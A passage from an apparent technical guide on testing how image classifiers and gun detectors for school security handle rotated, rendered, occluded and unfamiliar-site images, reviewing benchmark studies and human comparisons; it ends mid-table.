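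The researchers also tested YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, on 13 of the objects. It was right on 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified, so many of the same poses were difficult for both models. The overlap varied by object. Among the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, YOLOv3 got only 0.3% of the school bus poses right, but 67% of the umbrella poses.

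### Thirty-eight networks on one set of poses

Abbas and Deny used the same rendering software for a more controlled test. They placed each of their 17 objects upright at a fixed distance, then rotated it about one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees. With three axes and three backgrounds per object, this gave 27,540 images. They counted poses within 10 degrees of upright as usual and compared them with the rest.

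All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, with drops ranging from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaging 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained on about 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Its other results imply that it was right on more than 99% of upright objects, so a 14.5-point drop from that level would leave it wrong on about 15% of the rotated ones.

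The two tests differ in too many ways for the 15% and 97% figures to show that networks had nearly solved the problem in four years.

| | Alcorn and colleagues | Abbas and Deny, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | All three angles random | One axis at a time |
| Distance and position | Random | Fixed, with the object near the centre |
| Usual poses | Included | Excluded, within 10 degrees of upright |
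| Background | Plain grey | Two photographs and plain grey |
| Headline figure | Median accuracy over objects | Drop from upright accuracy |
| Networks | Mainly Inception-v3 | 38, including Noisy Student |

Abbas and Deny also ran a version much closer to the earlier experiment, rotating objects randomly about all three axes and shrinking them by random amounts, sometimes until the researchers could barely recognise them. The best network scored 75%. The worst-affected network lost 78.2 points, so it can't have scored more than 21.8%. Both were tested on the same images, which is good evidence that the choice of network made a large difference. The objects still stayed in the middle of the picture, so the 75% is not directly comparable with the earlier 3.09%.

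Inception-v3 was already an established network in 2018, and the newest networks in the later study date from 2022, so neither result is a reasonable estimate of how a product on sale today would perform.

The pattern of errors is more useful to a tester than the scores. Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned about 90 degrees, and partly recovered towards 180. A truck on its side was harder to recognise than a truck on its roof, so a test that included only upright and upside-down objects would miss the worst poses. Rotations in depth were slightly harder than in-plane rotations for most networks. Performance also varied widely between objects. The best network recognised a forklift in all 100 two-axis rotations, but mistook a mountain bike for a unicycle in several poses and a cannon for a harp.

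Some errors came from ambiguous views rather than a fault in the network. A jeep seen from underneath could be almost any car, and a hammerhead shark whose head is out of sight looks like other sharks. The researchers judged such cases by eye and didn't ask people to label the images, so we don't know what share of the errors the network could have avoided.

They also found a simple rule for combinations. For most networks, the chance of a correct label on an object that was both rotated and shrunk was close to the product of the two separate chances:

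$$P(\text{correct, both}) \approx P(\text{correct, rotated}) \times P(\text{correct, shrunk}).$$

If a classifier is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of small ones, the rule predicts 56% on objects that are both. The rule is useful for planning, but it can fail where accuracy matters most. For example, it would have wrongly predicted from Athena Security's separate results for angle and distance that the software never missed an end-on gun at 30 feet. A combination that is common at the site needs its own test.

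### Views missing from training

Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images get better results, which suggests that seeing more views helps, but those networks also differ in size and training method. Madan and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the mix of views in the training data. As that data covered more combinations of category and viewpoint, their networks did better on the combinations it left out.

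They arranged their images in a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. For the toy vehicles, the rows were bus, car, helicopter, monster truck, plane and tank, and the columns were six directions around the turntable. They withheld six of the 36 combinations from training, one in each row and column. A network might train on tanks from five directions and other vehicles from the sixth, but never on a tank from the sixth. They then tested whether it could handle the missing combination.

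Scores may have improved because a larger set of views is more likely to include some that closely resemble the withheld one. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the nearest viewpoints and added ones farther and farther away. Scores on the withheld combinations still rose. The researchers also trained networks on rendered cars seen only from front to side, then tested them on views from the side and back. Networks with more varied training again named the cars more accurately.

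For reporting both an object's name and its orientation, two separate networks, one for each task, did far better on the withheld combinations than one network that shared its layers between the tasks. The separate networks kept this lead even when they had an eighth as many artificial neurons, so greater size wasn't the reason. On familiar combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better.

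A tester can use the same grid to ask a vendor which views of each object its training images include. The rows would list pistol, rifle, phone and umbrella, and the columns would list the views that matter at the site. If the vendor can answer, the rendered test should start with the combinations missing from the training images. For example, if all the end-on training images show phones, the classifier may have learned to label end-on objects as phones.

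Many views of the same few objects aren't enough. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 difficult renders of each of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes. With one 3D model per class, the network could learn the surface details of a particular school bus, or use the plain grey background to tell renders from photographs. The researchers suspected that many more 3D models would help, but didn't have enough good ones to test this.

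The tester shouldn't give the vendor the 3D models used in the test. If the test used five pistol models, for example, a vendor who trained on renders of them could get excellent results in every pose without getting any better at recognizing a sixth pistol.

### Larger collections and newer networks

A shortage of good 3D models limited both older rendering studies, but it is less of a problem now. *MAPS* (2026) provides 2,618 models covering 560 ImageNet classes, with separate controls for the camera's direction, height, roll and distance, and for lighting and background colour. A researcher can therefore turn the camera without changing its distance from the object, which avoids the main difficulty in interpreting the 97% figure.

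The researchers inspected every 3D model by eye and also tested whether a reference classifier could recognise it in at least one arrangement of camera, light and background. This test is fairly lenient because it searches for the best pose instead of the worst. It shows that a model is recognisable from at least one view, but a tester who needs a reliable starting pose should still check several ordinary views.

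*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses 46,207 3D models in 1,156 categories, each rendered from 36 viewpoints level with or above the object. It ranks the 36 views of each object and reports results at four points in the ranking, including the first and the last. This is a good format for a test report because it shows results for the easiest and hardest views as well as some in between. However, the researchers shifted all their camera angles by 10 degrees to avoid views exactly in line with the object, which hide much of its shape. For a gun detector, the view straight down the barrel is one of the most important, so a test should include it.

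Rendered views can also be much closer together. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined household objects every 5 degrees around a full circle, for 590,400 views in total. It found that changing the viewpoint could make the output of foundation models (general-purpose networks that engineers adapt to particular tasks) unstable, which significantly affected the tasks built on them.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared recent networks on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to which object. Accuracy typically declined as the view moved away from the reference views. DINOv3 was generally the most accurate, but on coat racks and guitar stands it was among the worst at the most extreme views. The researchers suspect that very thin objects are especially sensitive to viewpoint. Segmentation is a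 different task from classification, but the result suggests that choosing a classifier by its average accuracy over all objects is risky. For example, good results on chairs and buses may not carry over to a rifle seen nearly end-on, which is also thin.

### Renders and photographs

A classifier may fail on a render for reasons unrelated to the object's pose. The edges may be too sharp, the lighting may be unrealistic, or the 3D model may lack detail on its underside because its maker didn't expect it to be seen. To test how much renders differ from photographs for a classifier, Alcorn and colleagues took 56 photographs of real objects and made a render of each with the same pose and background. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the render the same label in 71.4% of pairs.

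The classifier gave the render and the photograph the same label in 40 of the 56 pairs. The researchers regard this as high similarity, and with 1,000 labels to choose from, it is far above chance. In the other 16 pairs, the label changed although the pose had not. Some of those changes may have been harmless, such as from one type of car to another. But a tester can't ignore a difference this large between renders and photographs if a good classifier loses 15 points between upright and rotated renders.

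They also started from photographs, collecting 150 that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproducing each as a render. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the network misclassified 98.3% of the renders too, but this figure overstates the agreement because the network also got most random renders wrong. Where the photograph looked ordinary, the network classified about 45% of the renders correctly, so those 3D models were easier for it to recognise than the real objects. The most direct evidence came from filming a real phone, street sign, umbrella and pair of jeans. The network recognised all four in their usual poses and misclassified them in some unusual ones, which shows that such failures occur outside the renderer, but not how often.

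The effect of viewpoint can be much smaller on real video. Abbas and Deny tested their networks on about 10,000 frames filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, compared with the 29.5-point drop on renders. The difference shows how strongly the result depends on which poses are in the test. It doesn't prove that the renders were unrealistic, because a person walking around a bench never sees it upside down.

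The gap between renders and photographs also appears when engineers train on renders. In *Ultimate3D* (2026), researchers fine-tuned vision-language models on synthetic pictures and tested them on real photographs from ImageNet3D. The models improved by an average of 15.2 points at judging which way an object faced, but got worse at recognising long shots, in which the object is small. The researchers attribute this to their synthetic long shots, which showed a clean object in the centre of the picture, while real ones are cluttered. A rendered test of distant pistols could have the same flaw and make the task look easier than it is.

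The check on upright renders can't rule out these problems, because a renderer may be realistic in one pose and not in another. Let $g(\theta)$ be the accuracy on photographs minus the accuracy on renders at pose $\theta$, with 0 standing for the usual pose. Then

$$\text{drop on photographs} = \text{drop on renders} + g(0) - g(\theta).$$

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies a pistol in 96% of photographs and 95% of renders when the pistol is side-on, but in only 60% of photographs and 40% of renders when it is end-on. Accuracy drops by 55 points on renders and 36 on photographs, so the renders overstate the effect of rotation by 19 points. Comparing renders with photographs only in the upright, side-on pose would miss this error, because accuracy in that pose differs by just one point.

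To measure $g(\theta)$, the tester needs photographs in the difficult poses as well as the easy one. The tester can mount a replica on a tripod, photograph it with the site's own camera at about twenty marked angles, and render a matching 3D model at the same angles. Repeating this with several replicas is enough to reveal a large discrepancy between renders and photographs. If the same poses are worst in both, the tester can use the renders to choose poses for a larger test with real objects, even if the accuracy figures differ. If the two give conflicting results on whether an important pose is difficult, the tester should rely on the photographs.

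## Comparing people and current models on unusual poses

Abbas and Deny's test of rotated objects had no human baseline. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) provided one for a similar test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, giving the same images to 24 people and 12 models.

### Fifty-one objects, upright and rotated

The researchers chose 51 ImageNet categories and found a 3D model for each. Every object had a clear upright pose and looked different from different sides. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the network with the smallest drop in Abbas and Deny's comparison, labelled every object correctly when it was upright. The researchers then rendered each object in 180 random rotations on a blank background. For each object, they kept one rotated view that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled, except for six objects that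 it never mislabelled. The final set of 147 images had 51 upright views, 51 rotated views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 45 that it had mislabelled.

Each image came with two labels to choose from, one correct and one wrong. If EfficientNet had misclassified the image, the wrong label was the one it had given. Otherwise, the wrong label was usually EfficientNet's second-ranked label.

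Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured squares followed, and then the two labels appeared. Everyone later repeated the task on the same images with no time limit, taking two seconds per image on average. Nobody saw the same object in more than one pose.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
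| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Mean of five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

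With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. The vision-only networks lost over 30 points of accuracy, even SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The seven vision-language models ranged from near-human accuracy to below chance, so knowing that a product uses a vision-language model is not enough to predict how well it will do.

Guessing earns 50% on this test, which makes the scores look closer together than they are. If a viewer recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses on the rest, the score $s$ is

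$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2s - 1.$$

By this formula, people with unlimited time recognised about 98% of the rotated objects, GPT-4o 70% and SWAG 40%. These figures are rough, because a network biased towards the wrong label will score below chance. The scoring also counted any reply outside the two labels as wrong, which may partly explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%.

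At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the vision-only networks. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that recurrent processing, which the flickering squares would interrupt, needs more time than that. People may also need longer to gather enough evidence. Eye movements probably don't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because they start later. The unlimited-time score appears to come from the 12 people who had already seen the same images for 150 milliseconds, and that earlier viewing may have helped them slightly.

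### Did the design favour people?

Nearly half of the rotated images were in the test because a neural network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. This biased the test against other networks that shared its weaknesses, as the five vision-only networks did. They averaged 54.2% on the images EfficientNet had failed on and 80.0% on those it had recognised, while people with unlimited time did about equally well on both.

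The researchers therefore compared people and networks on the recognised images alone. SWAG scored 82% and people nearly 100%. Because this comparison used only 51 images, SWAG's true accuracy on such views could be from about 70% to 90%, which is still well below people's.

Weighting the two groups of images by how often they would occur would narrow the gap between people and the vision-only networks. In Abbas and Deny's main test, EfficientNet was wrong on about 15% of rotated objects. If that rate applied here, the vision-only networks would average 0.85 × 80.0 + 0.15 × 54.2, or 76.1%, on randomly rotated objects, which is about 23 points below people instead of 32.

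Neither calculation removes the bias in the wrong labels, which came from EfficientNet even for the images it had recognised. The wrong label was "neck brace" for a rotated backpack, and "hair slide" for one view of a canoe and "toaster" for the other. A network had rated these labels plausible, but few people would hesitate over them. Labels that people tend to confuse would probably have lowered the human score. Someone testing a gun detector should use alternatives such as "phone" or "umbrella", because confusing these objects with a gun matters at the site, whether or not a network is likely to confuse them.

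The blank backgrounds are less of a problem for the main conclusion. The upright objects had no background either, so the missing scenery can't by itself explain why accuracy fell when the objects were turned. Ollikka and colleagues also tested the five vision-only networks on objects within 10 degrees of upright, and all scored between 91.1% and 100%. But a real background could make the loss from rotation larger or smaller. A road under an overturned truck gives a clue to what it is, while a cluttered room makes any object harder to pick out.

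Small differences between the top scores mean little. Rewording the question for the 45 hardest images raised GPT-4o's score from 76% to 78% and lowered Gemini's from 95% to 91%. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and people was only 1.2 points.

The reason Gemini did so well is unknown. It may have trained on more pictures of rotated objects, or on pictures of these 3D models, which were available online. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that a vision-language model can reconsider an image in light of the two labels, as a person can. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models had the same opportunity.

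### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Two viewers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency, which applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose two viewers are right on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

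$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A kappa of 1 means the viewers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

For example, suppose a person and a network are each right on 70 of 100 images. By chance alone, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the images (0.49 + 0.09). If they are both right on 60 images and both wrong on 20, the observed share is 80% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of the time one viewer would have to copy the other's answer, and otherwise answer independently, to produce the observed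 overlap. Here, the network would be copying about half of the person's answers.

Ollikka and colleagues calculated kappa on the rotated images for the five vision-only networks and the people who had 40 milliseconds. Each person had seen only a third of the images, so the researchers combined the answers of three people at a time to make four complete sets. The networks' mistakes overlapped significantly more with one another's than with people's. For example, the networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks did not.

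The researchers concluded that people rely more on an object's overall structure, while networks rely more on its details. This is plausible, but they based it on looking through examples, and they acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

The finding that networks resemble one another is better supported, but the study's design exaggerates the resemblance. A network's failures determined many of the images and all the wrong labels, which would push other networks towards the same mistakes. The significance test also treated 30 pairs of viewers as independent, although they came from only nine sets of answers. Klein and colleagues note that the study gives no confidence intervals for kappa. In their simulations, the interval for a single pair was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and this comparison used only 96. When they reanalysed a larger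 set of experiments on distorted images, the general difference between people and machines remained, but many differences between individual networks were not statistically significant.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when one viewer is much more accurate than the other. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether viewers could recognise a layout from a new viewpoint, and reports an average kappa of 0.05 between people and models. People were right 86% of the time and the models about 30%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa can't exceed about 0.13, even if the model never succeeds where the person fails. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also points out that a model's kappa with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. For a very accurate model, it is more useful to look at the few images it gets wrong.

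Some newer models make mistakes much more like people's, at least on one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on silhouettes of objects, and 34 were more accurate than people. Thirty of those had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another. The other four, all closed commercial models, matched the human level, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency. Silhouettes differ from rotated objects, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every current model fails in unfamiliar ways.

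In school gun detection, this matters mainly for false alarms, because reviewers see only the images the software flags. If the same harmless objects fool both the software and the reviewers, human review will remove fewer false alarms.

### Evidence on newer models

No one appears to have published a test of models released in 2025 or 2026 on the 147 images. The 2024 scores are therefore not evidence that a current model from the same company is weak. Extrapolating from them would also be unwise because models available in the same year differed by more than 50 points.

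Good results on ordinary changes of view may not carry over to stranger ones. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 visual tests, many of them taken from clinical assessments of patients. The three models struggled with overlapping and occluded shapes but recognised objects well across different 3D views. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored only 62.5% on Ollikka's rotated objects.

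*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compares people and networks on matching objects across viewpoints. Each trial used two images of the same object from different viewpoints and one image of another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9 and the network VGGT scored 83.0, a difference that was not significant. DINOv2, a network trained on single images, scored 28.5. VGGT contains DINOv2 and was also trained on groups of pictures of the same scene, from which it learned to predict distances and camera positions. That extra training probably explains much of the gap between the two networks, though the researchers also used different methods to get an answer from each. The result shows that a network can match shapes across views as well as people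 do, but not that it can name a rotated object, because VGGT didn't have to name anything.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025), the segmentation study that included DINOv3, tested seven networks. Each network received example photographs with the objects marked, then marked the same kinds of object in photographs from other angles. The score was the area of overlap between the region the network marked and the true region, divided by the total area the two covered.

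DINOv3 scored 0.809 with examples from four angles between 0 and 90 degrees. It still scored 0.773 with examples from only one angle and test views 15 to 90 degrees away. Another network, TIPS, fell from 0.667 to 0.462 between the same two conditions. For most networks, scores fell fastest over the first few steps away from the example view, then levelled off.

How well a model outlines objects may have little to do with how well it names them. SigLIP 2 had one of the lowest segmentation scores when given a single example angle (0.481), but its predecessor, SigLIP, named Ollikka's rotated objects better than every vision-only network did. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ, but a buyer still shouldn't use a segmentation score to choose a classifier.

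Some views may be hard for any viewer. *Not all Views are Created Equal* distinguishes rare views from accidental ones, in which the camera happens to line up with an object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. On household objects, CLIP's top five predictions included the correct label for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of rare views and 3.0% of accidental views. A pistol pointed straight at the camera is close to an accidental view, so a tester needs a human baseline for that pose before attributing errors to the classifier.

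The same researchers found that nine networks agreed moderately on which views were accidental, but hardly at all on which were rare and unstable. They measured agreement from the networks' internal outputs, not from wrong labels. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using a free classifier to find a vendor's weak poses, because it may reveal the views that hide an object's shape but miss weaknesses specific to the product.

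### Recognising an object and judging its rotation

Several recent tests on which models score poorly measure whether a model can tell how far an object has turned, which is a different skill from recognising the object. A classifier that gave the same output for a bus at every angle would be ideal for naming buses but could not judge their rotation. Conversely, a person can see that an unfamiliar tool has turned between two photographs without knowing what it is called.

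*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a whole photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The models, which included GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always recognised upright photographs, and several did well on upside-down ones, but none could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270. On the larger set of 300 photographs, GPT-4o was right on 69% of those turned by 90 degrees and 19% of those turned by 270. The average, 44%, is not far from the 50% it would get if it knew a photograph was on its side and guessed which way.

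People averaged more than 97%, but this score is slightly inflated because it comes from the three people whose answers Niu and colleagues had used to discard confusing photographs.

In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on comparing views of the same product, using 73 products photographed on a turntable. GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time about whether the product had turned. It correctly classified the turn as small, medium or large 53.1% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people and 33.3% for guessing.

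When asked for the exact angle of rotation, three open models that the researchers examined more closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and still did so when given no image. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal signals estimated the rough size of the turn better than the models' own answers did, so the signals contained information about the rotation that was missing from the answers.

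Neither test asked models to name an object, so a low score on either doesn't show that a model failed to recognise one. The same is true of the *Ultimate3D* results on which way an object faces, which include newer models such as GPT-5.5. These tests would matter to a buyer who wanted software to report where a gun was pointing, but the buyer would have to ask for a label to find out whether the software can recognise the gun.

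### Repeating the test on a current model

Ollikka's images and code are public, so it is easy to test a current model on the same images. But a high score would be hard to interpret, because the model may have trained on them. New renders of different 3D objects avoid this problem. The tester should draw the poses at random or take them from the site's camera angles, and should not choose them based on any model's failures.

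A choice among ten labels is better than a choice between two, because random guessing is then correct only 10% of the time. For vision-language models, the tester should also try a second wording of the question to see how many answers change.

Gemini's safety filter blocked a few of Ollikka's images, and the researchers left those out of its score. That was reasonable for comparing how well models recognise objects. But in a weapons test, the tester should count a refusal as a miss. If a model refuses to label a picture because it contains a gun, the school gets no alert.

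## Testing on photographs and footage from new places

Renders and masked photographs show which views and coverings a classifier handles badly, but they poorly predict how often it will be right, as the IRUO results showed for masks. A masked photograph keeps the camera, lighting and background of the original, so if the original came from the same source as the training images, only the mask differs from what the classifier was trained on. At a new school, the camera, lighting and background all change at once. The tester therefore also needs real photographs and footage from places that supplied no training images.

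### Splitting by site, camera and object

Footage from buildings needs a stricter split than the one in IRUO, which kept all frames of one video on the same side. Two videos from the same camera still share a background, a lens and a position. If staff staged every gun recording beside the same blue door, a network could learn to report a gun whenever somebody stands there holding something dark. It could also learn to recognise one replica pistol by its scratches.

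The remedy is to label every recording with its site, camera and object, then hold out whole sites and whole objects. Suppose a team records ten replica guns in each of six schools, which gives 60 sets of recordings. It holds out two schools and three guns:

| | Seven training guns | Three held-out guns |
|---|---|---|
| Four training schools | 28 sets, for training | 12 sets |
| Two held-out schools | 14 sets | 6 sets |

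Only the six sets in the bottom right are new in both respects, so they give the fairest estimate of accuracy at a new school. The 26 sets that are new in one respect can't be used for training either, but they help diagnose errors. If accuracy is good on new guns in familiar schools but poor on familiar guns in new schools, the new places are causing the errors. Harmless objects need to be split the same way, because a network can also memorise a particular umbrella.

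Holding out a school's footage for testing also holds out its cameras. A separate split by camera helps estimate how the classifier will perform when a school that supplied training footage adds a camera. Engineers should choose the confidence threshold using a group of sites separate from those used for training and testing, because tuning it on the test footage makes the result look too good.

A buyer usually has no say in how the vendor divided its data. The simplest protection is to record footage after the vendor has delivered the model and to keep it from the vendor until the test is over.

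### ObjectNet: household objects at assigned angles

ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 pictures of household objects in 313 classes, is the best-known attempt to photograph objects without the usual habits of photographers. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (*ObjectNet*, 2019) recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to take the pictures at home.

Each worker picked an object they owned from a short list. An app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera position above the object, level with it or at 45 degrees. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined the object up with the box before taking the picture. Workers never saw example photographs, which might have led them to choose typical-looking objects. They could match the assigned rotation to within about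 20 degrees.

The method is quick enough to copy, at about a minute and a half per object, but the pictures need careful checking. The researchers discarded about 48% of the 95,824 pictures they received. In 23% of cases, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the pictures to adjust a model. Every picture has a red border one pixel wide so that people can recognise copies in training collections. A school that shares test footage could mark it in a similar way.

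Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's pictures of those classes. All six networks are now old, so these results can't be used to estimate the size of the drop for a current product. The objects in ObjectNet are mostly in the centre of the picture and rarely covered, so it tests pose and background much more than occlusion.

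The researchers attribute the drop to the controlled conditions. For ResNet-152, they report that accuracy differs between the best and worst settings by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging. The shared classes have about 164 pictures each, or roughly 41 per background, so the best of four backgrounds would typically score more than ten points above the worst even if the background made no difference. The same problem affects their observation that accuracy mostly recovers when only the best settings are kept. A tester can avoid it by using half the pictures to find the worst setting and the other half to measure accuracy in that setting.

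### How much of the drop came from cropping and labels?

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had received whole scenes, often containing several objects, although each network could give only one answer. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and tested six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in his own tests on whole pictures, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

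However, Borji's results for whole pictures were lower than the published ones, and he couldn't find out why because the original code wasn't available. Measured against the published scores, cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points, which would leave a drop of 25 to 35 points. If cropping had added the full 30 points to the published scores, the drop would be 10 to 15 points (Borji puts it at 15 or more). Either way, he agrees with Barbu and colleagues that the networks did much worse on ObjectNet. He cropped only the ObjectNet pictures, and cropping the ImageNet pictures might have raised those scores as well.

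Wrong labels account for an unknown share of the errors. Borji found a pillow, a skirt and a tray that he considered mislabelled, and pairs of classes that people could easily confuse, such as "envelope" and "letter", but he gives no count. The original study's figure of about 95% for human accuracy doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because seven people named the objects present in a scene, which is easier than giving the one label scored as correct.

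For someone testing a camera system, the argument about cropping is mostly about what to measure. A camera doesn't draw a box around the gun, so the score on whole frames is closer to what the school will get. The score on crops shows whether the software could have recognised the gun if it had located it. Running both tests on the same footage shows whether the software is failing to locate the gun or to recognise it. The argument about labels is easier to settle in advance. A second person can relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels, and the two people can then review together every picture on which they disagree.

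### Separate scores for each condition

ObjectNet varies several conditions in the same picture, so it is hard to tell how much each one lowers accuracy. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to vary one condition at a time. They chose ten kinds of object, including cars, chairs and aeroplanes, and searched the internet for unusual pictures of them with terms such as "motorbike+batman", keeping only pictures that were unusual in a single respect. Three annotators then removed training images that looked too much like the test images.

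The enlarged version, *OOD-CV-v2*, added occlusion. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on both versions after the researchers fine-tuned it on the ordinary training images.

| What is unusual | 2021 version | Enlarged version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 83.9% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| Shape of the object | 73.2% | 68.7% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| Background | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 71.5% |
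| Occlusion | Not tested | 58.5% |

Occlusion lowered accuracy by 25.4 points and pose by 7.8. (The text of the enlarged study gives 15.4 for occlusion, which doesn't match its own table.) These drops depend on how severe the occlusions and poses were, so occlusion isn't necessarily three times as harmful as pose in general. The occluders were cut-outs of animals, plants and people, pasted over 40 to 60% of the object and 20 to 40% of the surroundings. Covering a tenth of each object would have lowered accuracy much less, and turning the objects upside down would probably have lowered it more than the poses in the set did.

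Test results depend heavily on the choice of pictures, as the two versions of the benchmark show. With the same type of network, an unusual background hurt performance the least of the five original conditions in the first version and the most in the second. A vendor's claim that its product "loses only 8 points on unusual poses" should therefore come with a description of the poses, and preferably the pictures.

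Separate scores for each condition are still much more useful than one combined score. Training ResNet-50 with PixMix, a method that blends training images with complex patterns, raised accuracy in unusual weather from 71.5% to 75.6% but left accuracy on unusual poses at about 76%. An average over all the conditions would have risen, which could have falsely reassured a buyer worried about end-on views.

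The ranking of conditions also depends on the task. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, fell from 40.6 with nothing unusual to 30.4 with unusual poses and 10.0 with occlusion. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct, across all confidence thresholds. It runs from 0 to 100 but is not the percentage of objects found. Occlusion cut the detector's score by three quarters but the classifier's accuracy by less than a third, so a classifier test could badly understate the effect of occlusion on a camera system.

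### Handguns in security footage

Guns pose an extra difficulty because most of the available pictures are the wrong kind. Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) note in *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* that most public handgun datasets show the weapon in profile, filling the whole picture, against a uniform background. In footage from a corridor, the gun may be 20 pixels long, half hidden by a hand and pointing towards the camera.

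Researchers trained several gun detectors on frames from a video game, footage of a man with a gun, and YouTube clips, mostly of shooting practice. They tested the detectors on 300 other YouTube images and on 300 images from the Monash Guns Dataset, in which people act out armed incidents in front of security cameras. YOLOv3's average precision was 61.4 on the YouTube images and 20.1 on the Monash images. The researchers' own method, which also uses the person's posture, scored 83.9 and 34.7.

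At the chosen threshold, the detector found 84% of the guns in the YouTube images and 34% of those in the Monash images. About nine in ten of its detections were correct in both sets. So in the new setting it missed most of the guns, and a school would not see many false alarms to warn it that something was wrong. But nearly every image contained a gun, so the test gives little information about false alarms.

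Part of the gap probably comes from an easy first test. The YouTube images came from only 12 clips, and the researchers added a mirror image of each image and selected training images at random, so the first test set may well have contained near-copies or mirror images of training images.

Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CCTV-Gun*, made the comparison between familiar and new footage the centre of their benchmark. They assembled 7,767 images from three sources:

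- MGD, the Monash dataset, with 2,857 images of acted scenes. The researchers discarded another 4,954 from the original collection because they were stock photographs.
- USRT, with 3,294 images of a mock attack seen by three cameras. About a third show a handgun.
- UCF, with 1,616 frames from videos of 57 real robberies and 17 real shootings. These are only 320 by 240 pixels, and the average handgun measures 16 pixels.

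They trained five detectors on part of each dataset and tested them on another part of it. Then they trained the same designs on two of the datasets and tested them on all of the third. The table gives average precision for handguns.

| Detector | MGD, same source | MGD, new | USRT, same source | USRT, new | UCF, same source | UCF, new |
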